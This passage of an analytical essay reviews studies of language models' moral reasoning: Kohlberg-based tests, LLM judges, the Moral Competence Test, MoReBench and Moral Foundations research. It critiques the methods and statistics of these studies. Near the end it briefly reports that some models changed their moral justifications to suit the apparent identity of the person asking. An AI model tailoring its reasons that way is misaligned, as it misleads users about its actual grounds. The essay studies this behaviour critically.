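ChatGPT and Llama 2 did much better on the new dilemmas, which counts against contamination as the main source of their scores. But the new dilemmas may be easier. One of Timmy's considerations is whether he should act on his "conscience and moral values of honesty and integrity", and another is whether he will get a bonus. It is easy to guess which of these a moral psychologist would rate more highly. Tanmay and colleagues reported no human scores on the new dilemmas, so any difference in difficulty is unknown.

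The results in other languages give some reason to suspect contamination in GPT-4. Its average on the original dilemmas fell from 55.6 in English to 44.0 across the five other languages, while its average on the new ones stayed at about 56. Some of the largest drops were on the Heinz dilemma, where it scored 64 in English, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. If GPT-4 had merely understood these languages less well, its scores on the new dilemmas should have fallen too. It may have learned from English discussions of the original dilemmas and made less use of them in other languages. However, the considerations for the original dilemmas are subtler and may have lost more in translation, and ChatGPT and Llama 2 did not show the same pattern.

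New dilemmas protect against contamination only until someone publishes them. Tanmay and colleagues published all four new dilemmas, with their considerations, in 2023. *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots* (Doering and Norman, 2025) used one of them, Monica's dilemma, in another test. The training data of later models could have included it.

Testing a model on a new dilemma does not rule out that it has learned Kohlberg's theory. A model trained on psychology textbooks could recognise that an item about human rights belongs near the top of the scale and one about a promotion near the bottom, whatever the dilemma. A psychology student could do the same, but most people who take the DIT have not read extensively about it.

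Familiar wording can also mislead a model. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers slightly reworded 30 published moral scenarios to change their meaning. One scenario described a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this 2.56 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.7. When the person instead paid off debts before buying food for their children, the human average fell to −0.32, but the model's rating rose slightly to 3.81. These were not DIT items, and the model may have responded to responsible-sounding words without remembering the original. Still, rewording DIT items this way would be a good test of whether models attend to the items' meaning.

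In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticise evaluations that give models ready-made scenarios with the moral features pointed out. The DIT goes further by listing 12 considerations and asking only which matter most. Rest had a good reason to use this format with people, who often understand more than they can explain, but language models have little trouble producing explanations. Other studies, such as *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), therefore have models write their own answers and assign stages to those.

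### The order of the items

Tanmay and colleagues found considerable variation between the 48 versions of each dilemma. Averaging over them keeps a model from scoring higher just because the best items come first, but it can hide how the model reached its score. A model that scores 55 on every ordering would be giving consistent weight to principles. A model that scores 80 on half the orderings and about 30 on the other half, where it answers by position, would not, but its average would also be 55.

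A later experiment with newer models suggests that the order in which options are presented can affect a model's moral rankings. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They used six sets of short stories, presented each pair in both orders, and used the answers to work out how each model ranked different kinds of violation. Reversing the order changed the ranking in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story set. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same ranking in three of its six sets. In one set, the violation that Grok had ranked worst dropped to second from the bottom when the order was reversed.

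When Wasson and colleagues averaged the answers across sets and orders, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking of moral values. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of their rankings in the individual sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less stable. Choosing between two violations is also a different task from ranking 12 considerations. But DIT studies that publish only an average could have the same problem.

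A model's decisions may be more consistent than its rankings. When Doering and Norman reworded their dilemmas without changing the underlying question, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several other models gave the same recommendation every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 73 percent of the time.

Han and Chua used the same prompts in all ten runs, so the small differences between runs do not show how much item order affected the answers. Future DIT studies could adapt the method of *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which measured how consistent models' answers were when the researchers reversed the answer options or used an alternate form of the test.

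### Reruns, and what counts as graduate level

Han and Chua compared the chatbots with Welch's analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance, and found significant differences on all four scores (p < 0.001). But ten runs of Claude 4 are more like one person taking the test ten times than like ten people taking it once. Claude 4's P scores had a standard deviation of 1.41, so the uncertainty in its average was about 1.41/√10, or 0.45 points. It would shrink to 0.14 points with a hundred runs. More runs can make almost any difference between two chatbots significant, but they don't show that the difference would remain if the prompts changed.

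ChatGPT 4o scored 44 on P in the 2025 preprint and 59.4 in Han and Chua's study, although both used the DIT-2. This 15.4-point gap is larger than any between Han and Chua's four chatbots. It is also more than five times the standard deviation of ChatGPT 4o's ten runs in their study (2.88), so the run-to-run variation they measured cannot explain it. The wording of the prompts may have differed, or OpenAI may have updated the model between the two studies.

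The standard deviations may not be reliable. Han and Chua report a mean P score of 57.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14 for Claude 4.1 over ten runs of the DIT-2. Under the usual scoring, each run should give an even P score, but no ten even numbers have that mean and standard deviation. Either Han and Chua departed from the usual scoring or the table contains an error.

Whether a model reasons at "graduate level" depends on which human scores it is compared with. Tanmay and colleagues' range for graduate students starts at 53, while the preprint gives 38.5 to 42.3 as typical. ChatGPT-4's score of 44 in the preprint is above the preprint's range but would be typical of a college student by Tanmay and colleagues' ranges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 72, and all four of Han and Chua's chatbots score above the lower limit of both graduate ranges, so the claim depends less on which range is used for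 these models.

Mixing old and new dilemmas causes a similar difficulty, because the human ranges that Tanmay and colleagues used come from the original DIT, but four of their nine dilemmas were new. On the five original dilemmas alone, ChatGPT and Llama 2 scored just below the range of 40 to 46 for college students and average adults. GPT-4's average hardly changes, but it too excludes the Doctor dilemma, which people had to answer. A later review, MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, repeats the comparison of GPT-4 with graduate students, though it lists the result under "surface competence".

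Han's 2023 trial of ChatGPT used only a single run, but it avoided this difficulty by comparing the model with students who had answered the same questions. The larger studies could have done the same by giving a group of people their prompts, including the new dilemmas and the changes in order.

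## Assigning stages to what models write, and what a high stage shows

Researchers can let a model answer a dilemma in its own words, rather than rank the DIT's ready-made considerations, and have a judge assign the answer to one of Kohlberg's stages. This is closer to Kohlberg's interview, but nobody asks follow-up questions, and the judge is often another language model. The judge's instructions are also far shorter than Kohlberg's manual. *EMNLP* (2025), a study of models acting as teachers, gave raters about a sentence on each stage, such as "Motivated by personal gain or reward" for stage 2.

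### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

The largest study of this kind is *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, which Aryan Kasat and three colleagues published in March 2026. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The six dilemmas were Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. The researchers posed each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers from each model to each version, more than 600 in all. A judge model then assigned each answer a stage, with a confidence score and an explanation.

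The table compares the results with the percentages that the paper gives for people.

| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Eighty-six percent of the answers fell in stage 5 or 6. The models' average stages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, and even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Larger models tended to score higher, but size explained only about 5 percent of the variation.

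The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.15). The averages were 5.20 for the direct question, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the moral philosopher. But the 0.41 gap between the direct question and the philosopher prompt is two fifths of the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring models. With only 13 models, this result cannot show that the prompt doesn't matter.

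Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism". Developers train chatbots to give answers that people, or other models, rate as helpful and ethical. Answers that mention rights, dignity and avoiding harm tend to rate well, so a model could learn to talk this way about any dilemma without reasoning through it. The researchers consider it demonstrated that models write in postconventional language. They hypothesize that this language does not reflect genuine moral reasoning, and they accept that confirming this would take evidence from inside the models.

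### Problems with the stage counts

The paper reports conflicting figures for how often models reached the top stages. The table above puts 10 percent of answers at stage 4 and 4 percent below it. But a chart of each model's results shows stage 4 answers only from Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, about 11 percent of each one's answers, and none at lower stages. That would put about 98 percent of all answers at stages 5 and 6. The chart fits the models' published averages, which have an overall mean of 5.38, while the table's percentages imply a mean of 5.12.

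The paper's comparisons with people conflict too. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In one place the models' divergences from the human distribution range from about 0.20 to 0.76, but in another they all exceed 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. Calculating the divergence from the table's percentages gives about 0.36 for all the answers pooled, though pooling can make the figure lower than the average for single models. These errors make the exact numbers unreliable, but the main finding still holds, because in either version the judges put the great majority of answers at the top of the scale.

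Kasat and colleagues checked whether their three judge models scored accurately by comparing the average stage each assigned, which was 5.42 for GPT-4, 5.47 for Claude Sonnet and 5.35 for Llama-3. Similar averages do not show that the judges agreed on individual answers. If one judge scores four answers 5, 5, 6 and 6 and another scores them 6, 6, 5 and 5, both average 5.5 but they disagree on every answer. All three judges had also received the kind of training that the researchers suspect of rewarding high-minded language, so all three may have scored such language too highly. The researchers acknowledge this risk and recommend checking the scores against human raters, but they did not do so themselves.

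*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) did include such a check, though for a different task. A scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of an answer, for example 40 for duty-based ethics and 30 for utilitarianism. Three trained people did the same, and their divisions had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's, where 1 means identical proportions. This is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer who gave every theory 20 points without reading anything would reach 0.82 against a division of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

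Using human raters would still leave some doubt, because fluent writing can impress people too. In an earlier experiment, people rated moral explanations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that experiment, attributed the model's good ratings to its style. Raters of Kohlberg's interview at least had a detailed manual with instructions to look past the wording.

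The human percentages are poorly sourced. The paper credits them partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. That experiment recorded choices but not reasoning, so it cannot show how many people reason at each stage. The figure of about half at stage 4 is plausible for educated adults, given what Kohlberg's team found among the Chicago men. But the 5 percent at stage 6 cannot come from the final version of Kohlberg's manual, which does not score stage 6. Under that manual, the 31 percent of model answers at stage 6 would count as stage 5, and the one-stage gap between the lowest and highest models would disappear.

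The study collected no human answers to these six dilemmas. The models wrote essays averaging about 200 to 400 words, while Kohlberg's interviewees explained themselves aloud. Part of the difference between models and people may therefore be due to fluency. Researchers could measure this effect by asking people for written answers and mixing them with the models' answers before the judges score them.

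### Consistency and mismatched choices

Kasat and colleagues also thought the models were suspiciously consistent. The average stage varied only from 5.28 on the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 on the trolley problem. They report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model and conclude that the models gave "logically indistinguishable responses" to different problems. They write that people usually score well below 0.60.

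An intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between the subjects. The paper's appendix treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, which should yield one value for the whole group, not one for each model. But in another chart DeepSeek V3.1 has its own value, described as "notably low". DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku each had their answers split evenly between stages 5 and 6, so neither model was scored the same way every time.

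Two answers assigned the same stage can still differ. One stage 5 answer might defend a patient's right to know the truth and another the priority of life over property. The models' decisions also changed with the dilemma. Nearly all the models chose to break a rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly all followed the rule in the doctor dilemma, and they were divided over the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they ignored the dilemmas' content.

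The paper's most serious criticism is that some models' reasons did not fit their choices. Reasons and choices were fairly closely associated overall (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61). But several models, above all GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons at stages 5 and 6 for choices that the researchers matched to stages 3 and 4. The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling". It was weakest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained for reasoning.

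Kohlberg would have objected to matching choices with stages, because he held that people can defend either choice at any stage. Kasat and colleagues count breaking a rule as the principled choice in their charts. Yet a doctor who follows the rule against lying may do so out of respect for the patient's rights, and someone can argue at stage 5 that Heinz should try every lawful means before he steals. A model that gave such arguments would look incoherent under this coding even if its reasons supported its decision.

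A model would show a real mismatch if it argued at length that life matters more than property and then, without explanation, told Heinz to let his wife die. To find such cases, a judge would have to read each argument and check whether it supports the decision. The researchers propose a similar approach for future work, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer differs from the correct action.

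### Whether alignment training explains the language

It is plausible that alignment training produces postconventional language, but the study could not test this properly because all 13 models had been through some training of this kind. The study did not include the obvious comparison, which is the same models before that training, when they could only continue a text.

Kasat and colleagues offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model, as a partial control. They write that it had less moral training, used fewer moral terms and reached lower stages. It did use fewer moral terms, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B and the same as DeepSeek R1's. If anything, this suggests that a model can reach stage 5 without much moral vocabulary. The type of training also had no significant overall effect on stage (p = 0.065).

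The researchers also admit that Kohlberg's top stages and the aims of alignment training are much alike, since both favour rights, fairness and respect for persons. A model trained towards those aims will therefore score high whether it has learned to reason about them or only to mention them. The researchers argue that this undermines high scores as evidence of good reasoning, but it undermines them equally as evidence of empty rhetoric.

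### Development in a system without a childhood

Kohlberg's theory described how one person changes over the years. Kasat and colleagues ordered different models by size and treated the difference between each model and the next as a step in development. When a model scored lower than the one before it, they call this regression, although the two often came from different companies and neither had turned into the other. Scoring copies of a single model saved at intervals during its training would be closer to what Kohlberg described.

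Even that would not be much like growing up. Kohlberg thought people needed years of practice in role-taking to advance. A language model learns from text that contains all the stages at once, from children's excuses to arguments about constitutions, so there is little reason to expect it to go through them in order.

The paper says that it uses Kohlberg's scheme only as a yardstick and makes no claim about moral development as such. But it defines ventriloquism as the language of mature reasoning "without the underlying developmental trajectory". Whether someone has an ability is a separate question from how they acquired it, since a person who learned chess only from books may still play well.

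The tests for genuine reasoning also depend on the comparison with human development. Kasat and colleagues expected that if a model really reasoned, its answers would vary between dilemmas, change in response to prompts and move towards the human pattern, with most at stage 4. A group of moral philosophers would probably fail these tests too, yet it would be odd to conclude that they were only imitating moral reasoning. They would argue at stage 5 about nearly every dilemma, change little if asked to reason step by step, and differ sharply from typical adults.

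Enthusiasts are no more justified in treating a high stage as evidence of development. Kohlberg believed that a person who reaches stage 5 has understood the earlier stages and found them inadequate. A judge who places a model's essay at stage 5 is classifying only the kind of argument in it, which doesn't show whether the model developed through the earlier stages.

### The Moral Competence Test

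A high stage could still be informative if the model also applied its principles to arguments it disliked. The German psychologist Georg Lind designed the Moral Competence Test (MCT) to measure whether people do this. In one of its two dilemmas, a doctor considers ending a patient's life, and in the other, two workers break the law in a dispute with their company. For each dilemma, people rate six arguments for what the characters did and six against, on a scale from −4 to +4. Each side has one argument for each of Kohlberg's stages.

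Lind's C-index is the share of the variation in a person's 24 ratings that depends on the stage of the arguments:

C = 100 × (variation between stages) / (total variation)

Someone who rates both sides' stage 6 arguments at +4, both sides' stage 5 arguments at +3, and so on down scores 100. Someone who rates every argument for their own side at +4 and every argument against it at −4 scores 0. By convention, scores below 10 are low, 10 to 29 medium, and 30 or above high.

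Rashid, Skelly and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, gave the test 50 times each to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 between May and July 2023. Both versions rated stage 6 arguments highest on average (1.76 and 2.33) and stage 2 arguments lowest (−0.75 and −0.56). The average C-index was 19.32 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 29.03 for ChatGPT 4.0. Both count as medium, and the researchers compared them to the scores of doctors in training. They concluded that later versions might help physicians with ethical decisions, but that ChatGPT was not ready yet because some runs scored low.

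The scores look weaker when compared with those from random answers. If someone rated all 24 arguments at random, the averages for the six stages would still differ by chance, and these differences would account for 5/23 of the total variation on average. The expected C-index is therefore about 22, which also counts as medium. ChatGPT 4.0 scored clearly above this over 50 runs, but ChatGPT 3.5 scored slightly below it.

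Neither version answered at random, however. The average ratings for the workers' dilemma show what else mattered:

| Share of variation in average ratings, workers' dilemma | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the argument | 54% | 31% |
| Side (for or against the workers) | 19% | 63% |

ChatGPT 4.0 disapproved of what the workers did, and its ratings depended about twice as much on which side an argument took as on its stage. It rated a stage 3 argument against the workers 3.70 and a stage 6 argument for them 2.04. ChatGPT 3.5 distinguished the stages more clearly on average, but its ratings varied much more between runs, which lowers the C-index of a single run. Steadier answers, as well as better judgment, may therefore have contributed to the newer version's higher score.

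Rashid and colleagues point out that the test does not assign anyone a stage and that Lind meant it for comparing groups, not for testing one participant repeatedly. They add that both dilemmas may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Researchers who use the test with people also check that results from a translated version fit the theory's predictions. *Impact of goal orientation on moral competence development in youth*, a study that used the Polish version, lists four requirements, including that people prefer higher stages and that scores rise with education. ChatGPT only roughly met the requirement about preferring higher stages, since it rated stage 1 above stage 2, and the link with education has no obvious meaning for a model.

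In the *Journal of Media Ethics*, Bajpai, Sameer and Fatima reported that people consistently outscored chatbots such as ChatGPT on the MCT. In a preprint of the study, *Insights into Moral Reasoning Capabilities of AI*, they concluded that chatbots had not yet reached human-level moral reasoning. They also gave both groups a questionnaire about moral values, on which the models stressed harm and fairness and gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity. They suggest that this weighting reflects how often each value appears in the models' training text.

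The MCT results are a useful check on the high stages assigned to models, because they show that a model can prefer principled arguments and still mark down good arguments for the side it opposes. But they concern early chatbots and two published dilemmas. A lower C-index is evidence of less even-handed ratings, and even-handedness is only one part of moral reasoning. People who care a great deal about a dilemma may also score low because they rate its arguments less even-handedly.

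### Finding the relevant considerations

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), the philosophers Zhu and Lazar challenged the sceptics by reanalysing MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. Strong models had covered only about 60 to 75 percent of those points. Zhu and Lazar thought this was partly because the test compared the models' essays with lists of criteria, and a good essay leaves some points out.

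They therefore asked the models to write rubrics too. On 100 cases, the rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays covered 68 to 72 percent. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only the models had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made.

About 59 percent of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or the limits of one's knowledge, such as separating facts from assumptions, rather than new moral considerations. On consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of roles, the models had 1,448 points of their own and the philosophers had 1,330. This near parity is still striking for systems that supposedly only imitate the sound of moral reasoning.

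Much smaller models, however, did about as well. LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, wrote rubrics that covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, although its essays covered only 54 percent. Small models may identify what matters morally nearly as well as large ones. But long, general lists also score well on this measure, because a rubric gains credit for each point it shares with the philosophers' rubric and loses none for irrelevant entries.

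Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rules by combining several requirements or tying a good answer to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44 percent of the criteria to make them more general, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar's objection to the wording is reasonable, but two of the graded models helped revise the marking scheme. The new scores also separate the models poorly. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9 and above Claude Sonnet 4's 84.2.

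Nobody scored human essays against these rubrics, so a philosopher's essay may have scored no higher than the original 60 to 75 percent. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas that ask for moral analysis. Lazar had earlier worked with Kilov and colleagues on a harder test, which hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and used no loaded words to draw attention to them. MINT Research reports that several models did significantly worse than people on this test, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out the relevant facts.

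These results suggest that models can identify the considerations that bear on a moral problem, and do so more reliably when someone tells them there is one to analyse. This counts against the strong version of ventriloquism, because a system that had learned only a lofty tone would not name most of the specific points philosophers raise about a new case.

### The same verdict on different grounds

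A model can know the relevant considerations without deciding by them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts and stated grounds of people and models on 500 short cases. Three of five human annotators judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

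The annotators and models differed more in their reasons. In one case, someone is asked whether they aren't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether one must pay the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across cases about duties and excuses, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38 percent, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. The models also appealed much less to promise-keeping, the principle the annotators cited most in those cases.

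Machidon and colleagues stress how much more the leading models agreed with each other than with people. But the annotators did not agree closely on grounds either:

| Agreement on grounds | Between annotators | Between annotators and models | Between leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases, principles | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties, principles | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Duties, status of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
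| Justice, reason | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Agreement on principles is the number of principles both raters chose divided by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and promise-keeping, they share one of three principles and score 0.33. On this measure, models differed from annotators only slightly more than annotators differed from each other. The annotators also all came from Central Europe. The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is too large and regular to dismiss, but it shows a difference in emphasis more than a fundamentally different morality.

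Kohlberg's stages are too coarse to detect the difference Machidon and colleagues found, since an argument from a broken promise and one from harm can belong to the same stage. In both studies, the researchers could see only the reasons the models stated, which may not be what produced the verdicts. The same is true of people's stated reasons to some extent, as Rest pointed out.

Researchers can test whether a model's choices follow from weighing values by looking at the choices alone, without relying on its stated reasons. If a model judges harm worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than desecration, it should also judge harm worse than desecration. Philosophers call this transitivity, and without it no ranking of values can explain the choices. Wasson and colleagues found that the models' majority choices formed a consistent ranking in 36 of 60 sets. The model followed its ranking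 with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in only 8 sets.

They read this as a sign of weak and unstable structure, but the choices were far from random. Each set compared seven kinds of violation in 21 pairs, and coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking in only about one set in 400. Some of the consistency may come from the order of the options, though. A model that always chose the first option could produce a perfectly consistent ranking, which would reverse if the options were swapped. One of Grok's rankings did almost exactly that. Wasson and colleagues note that even a stable ranking would not prove that the model had weighed anything.

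*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers could identify which moral values a text involved from a model's internal activity. But it also describes models that endorsed a principle in the abstract and ignored it in a concrete case, or changed their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. A model must represent moral concepts internally to write about them convincingly, so finding such a representation does not show that it guides decisions. To test whether it does, researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the model's decisions change or only the way it describes them.

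## Whether these tests miss care reasoning in models

Gilligan complained that Kohlberg's scale neglected care and ranked women too low. The first complaint also applies to tests of language models, but the second doesn't because models have no sex. Reaching a high stage on Kohlberg's scale would not show whether a model can work out what a lonely parent needs.

Tanmay and colleagues come closest to raising this objection when they mention, in a single clause, that critics have accused Kohlberg's theory of gender bias. They then note that the theory remains influential, and they add no measure of care. Human studies have supported the charge of gender bias less well than the objection about care.

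### Three ways to neglect care

A test neglects care if it has no category for it, scores it low, or includes no problems in which care is at stake. Rescoring the answers with a new key could correct a low score, but it can't reveal care reasoning if the problems gave people no reason to think about care.

| Test | Has no category for care | Scores care low | Poses no problems about care |
|---|---|---|---|
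| Defining Issues Test | Partly: relationships share a category with self-interest | Yes | No, but many of its dilemmas are about public matters |
| Judges that assign Kohlberg's stages | Partly: relationships belong to stage 3 | Yes | Depends on the dilemmas |
| ETHICS benchmark | Yes | No: it does not rank kinds of reasoning | Partly: relationships appear, but the questions are about something else |

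The DIT's main fault is its scoring, because ranking concern for a relationship first adds nothing to the P score. The dilemmas leave more room for care, at least in the set given to models in 2023. Tanmay and colleagues describe the Heinz dilemma as a conflict between interpersonal and societal values, and the dilemmas about Monica's paper and the wedding of Timmy's friend as conflicts between interpersonal and professional values. But they assign concern for relationships to stage 3, so a model that gave most weight to what Timmy owes his friend would probably get a lower P score than one that gave most weight to his customers' right to privacy.

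In Han and Chua's study, the four chatbots gave between 15 and 22 percent of their ranking points to Personal Interests items. Researchers with the original rankings could separate the items about relationships from those about self-interest without running the test again, which could help show whether the test misses care reasoning.

When judges assign each answer a single stage, the results can miss care reasoning. If an essay defends the right to life and also considers what Heinz's wife would want, the judge will probably place it at stage 5. The small number of answers that Kasat and colleagues' judges placed at stage 3 therefore does not show how often the models reasoned about relationships. Trolley and lifeboat problems also leave little to say about relationships, because the people at risk are usually strangers.

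Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 short cases, in 2021. It has sections on commonsense morality, deontology (rules and duties), justice, utilitarianism and virtue, but none on care. Relationships still come up in its cases. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the speaker usually exercises with a trainer, but has stopped because she is taking a break after overworking herself. The model has to say whether this explanation is reasonable, and the correct answer is yes.

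Someone reasoning about care might ask how the trainer is, whether she can afford the lost income, and whether the speaker should keep in touch. None of these questions affects the correct answer. The model's English answer called her overwork a fair and relevant factor. Its Arabic answer rejected the explanation and called it pointless to continue with a trainer who could no longer train effectively. The Chinese answer mentioned her need for rest, but no answer in any language mentioned what the speaker might do for her.

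Machidon and colleagues asked people and models for the principles behind their judgments, but their list did not include care either. The options were harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. An annotator who thought a son had neglected his father would have had to choose something like beneficence or gratitude.

Promise-keeping is the item on that list most closely tied to relationships, and the models cited it less often than the annotators did in cases about duties. The researchers call it relational because it depends on trust and on other people relying on the promise. In everyday cases, the leading models cited respect more often than the annotators did (25.7 percent against 18.4 percent). Models may therefore favour general rules about how to treat anyone over what people owe each other because of their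 history. This is weak evidence, because a promise can bind strangers and much of care involves no promise.

### One answer scored three ways

An invented answer to the Heinz dilemma shows how far the scoring can matter:

> Heinz shouldn't break in yet. If he's arrested, his sick wife will have nobody to look after her. He should take her to see the druggist, who may find it harder to refuse someone he has met. He should ask her how much she wants him to risk, and think about what he could bear himself. If none of that works, he should take the drug and pay for it over time, because the druggist should get what he is owed.

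No trained rater has scored this answer. The scores below come from comparing each reason in it with the published descriptions of Kohlberg's stages and Lyons's two codes, justice and care.

| Reason | Kohlberg's stage | Lyons's code |
|---|---|---|
| His wife would have nobody to look after her | 3 | Care |
| The druggist may find it harder to refuse someone he has met | 3 | Care |
| Heinz should ask his wife how much she wants him to risk | 3 | Care |
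| He should think about what he could bear himself | 3 | Care or justice |
| The druggist should get what he is owed | 2 or 4 | Justice |

On Kohlberg's scale, 80 percent of the reasoning is at stage 3. The moral maturity score is 240 + 40 = 280 if the rater reads the last reason as a fair exchange (stage 2), and 240 + 80 = 320 if the rater reads it as respect for an obligation (stage 4). The global stage is 3 either way. Under Lyons's scheme, the predominant orientation is care, even if the coder follows Wark and counts concern for oneself as justice.

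The answer rates very differently on Skoe's levels. The speaker considers what the wife needs, what the druggist is owed and what Heinz can bear, and looks for a solution that sacrifices none of them. That fits level 3, the highest, though a strict rater might give 2.5 because the answer says little about Heinz himself. Skoe wrote her manual for other stories, so applying it to Heinz takes some judgment.

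Suppose someone answers, "He should steal it. She's his wife and she'll die without it. What happens to him doesn't matter." Kohlberg's stages and Lyons's codes don't distinguish this answer from the previous one, since both are stage 3 and both are care, but on Skoe's scale this one is level 2, self-sacrifice. A third speaker might say only that life comes before property, and that anyone who didn't know their own place in the story would agree. That answer would reach the top of Kohlberg's scale, even though the speaker hadn't thought about this particular wife.

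Kohlberg could defend the score of about 300. In the invented answer, the speaker says little about whether a right to life outranks a right to property. An interviewer would have pressed the speaker on this and might have drawn out a stage 5 argument. The score may therefore be a fair measure of reasoning about justice. It is misleading only if someone reads it as a measure of general moral maturity, which is how people tend to read claims that a model reasons at graduate level.

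### Evidence that models already value care

A defender of Kohlbergian tests could accept all this and reply that the omission hardly matters, because other tests show that care weighs heavily in models' moral judgments. Most of these tests are based on Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. According to the theory, moral judgments draw on several basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The theory treats care as a separate concern and does not rank it below the others.

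In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 one-sentence descriptions of people behaving badly or oddly and asked them to rate how wrong each act was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Kirgis then compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely.

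The models were selective in their harshness. Except for those made by xAI and Meta, they gave an average rating of about 0 to breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Larger and more capable models from the same company tended to differ more from the human ratings, putting more weight on care, fairness and liberty. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may differ.

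Farid and colleagues gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in several languages. The questionnaire asks people directly about their values. Care scores were relatively high in most of the languages. The researchers treat this result cautiously because a model's answers to such questionnaires can change with the wording of the prompt.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that 14 models represent care and the other foundations as distinct directions in their internal activity. The pattern forms during pretraining, when models learn to predict text, and later training partly changes it. Pushing a model's activity along one of these directions shifted its moral judgments predictably. This is better evidence than questionnaire answers because it suggests that the representation affects the model's judgments as well as its wording.

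### What "care" means on these tests

These results are less reassuring than they look, because "care" means something narrower here than it did for Gilligan. In one care violation Kirgis used, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In another, a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. Anyone can condemn the girl without knowing either student or deciding what to do for them.

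Gilligan used "care" to mean responsibility to particular people. A woman who hates cruelty wherever she sees it but leaves her brother to look after their sick father alone could get a very high Care score. Gilligan's interviewees would have asked what she owed her brother and her father.

Farid and colleagues use "care" in two senses in one paper. They define the moral foundation of care as concern with compassion and avoiding harm, but they define the "care ethics" they look for in models' reasoning as concern with maintaining relationships and with the details of particular ones.

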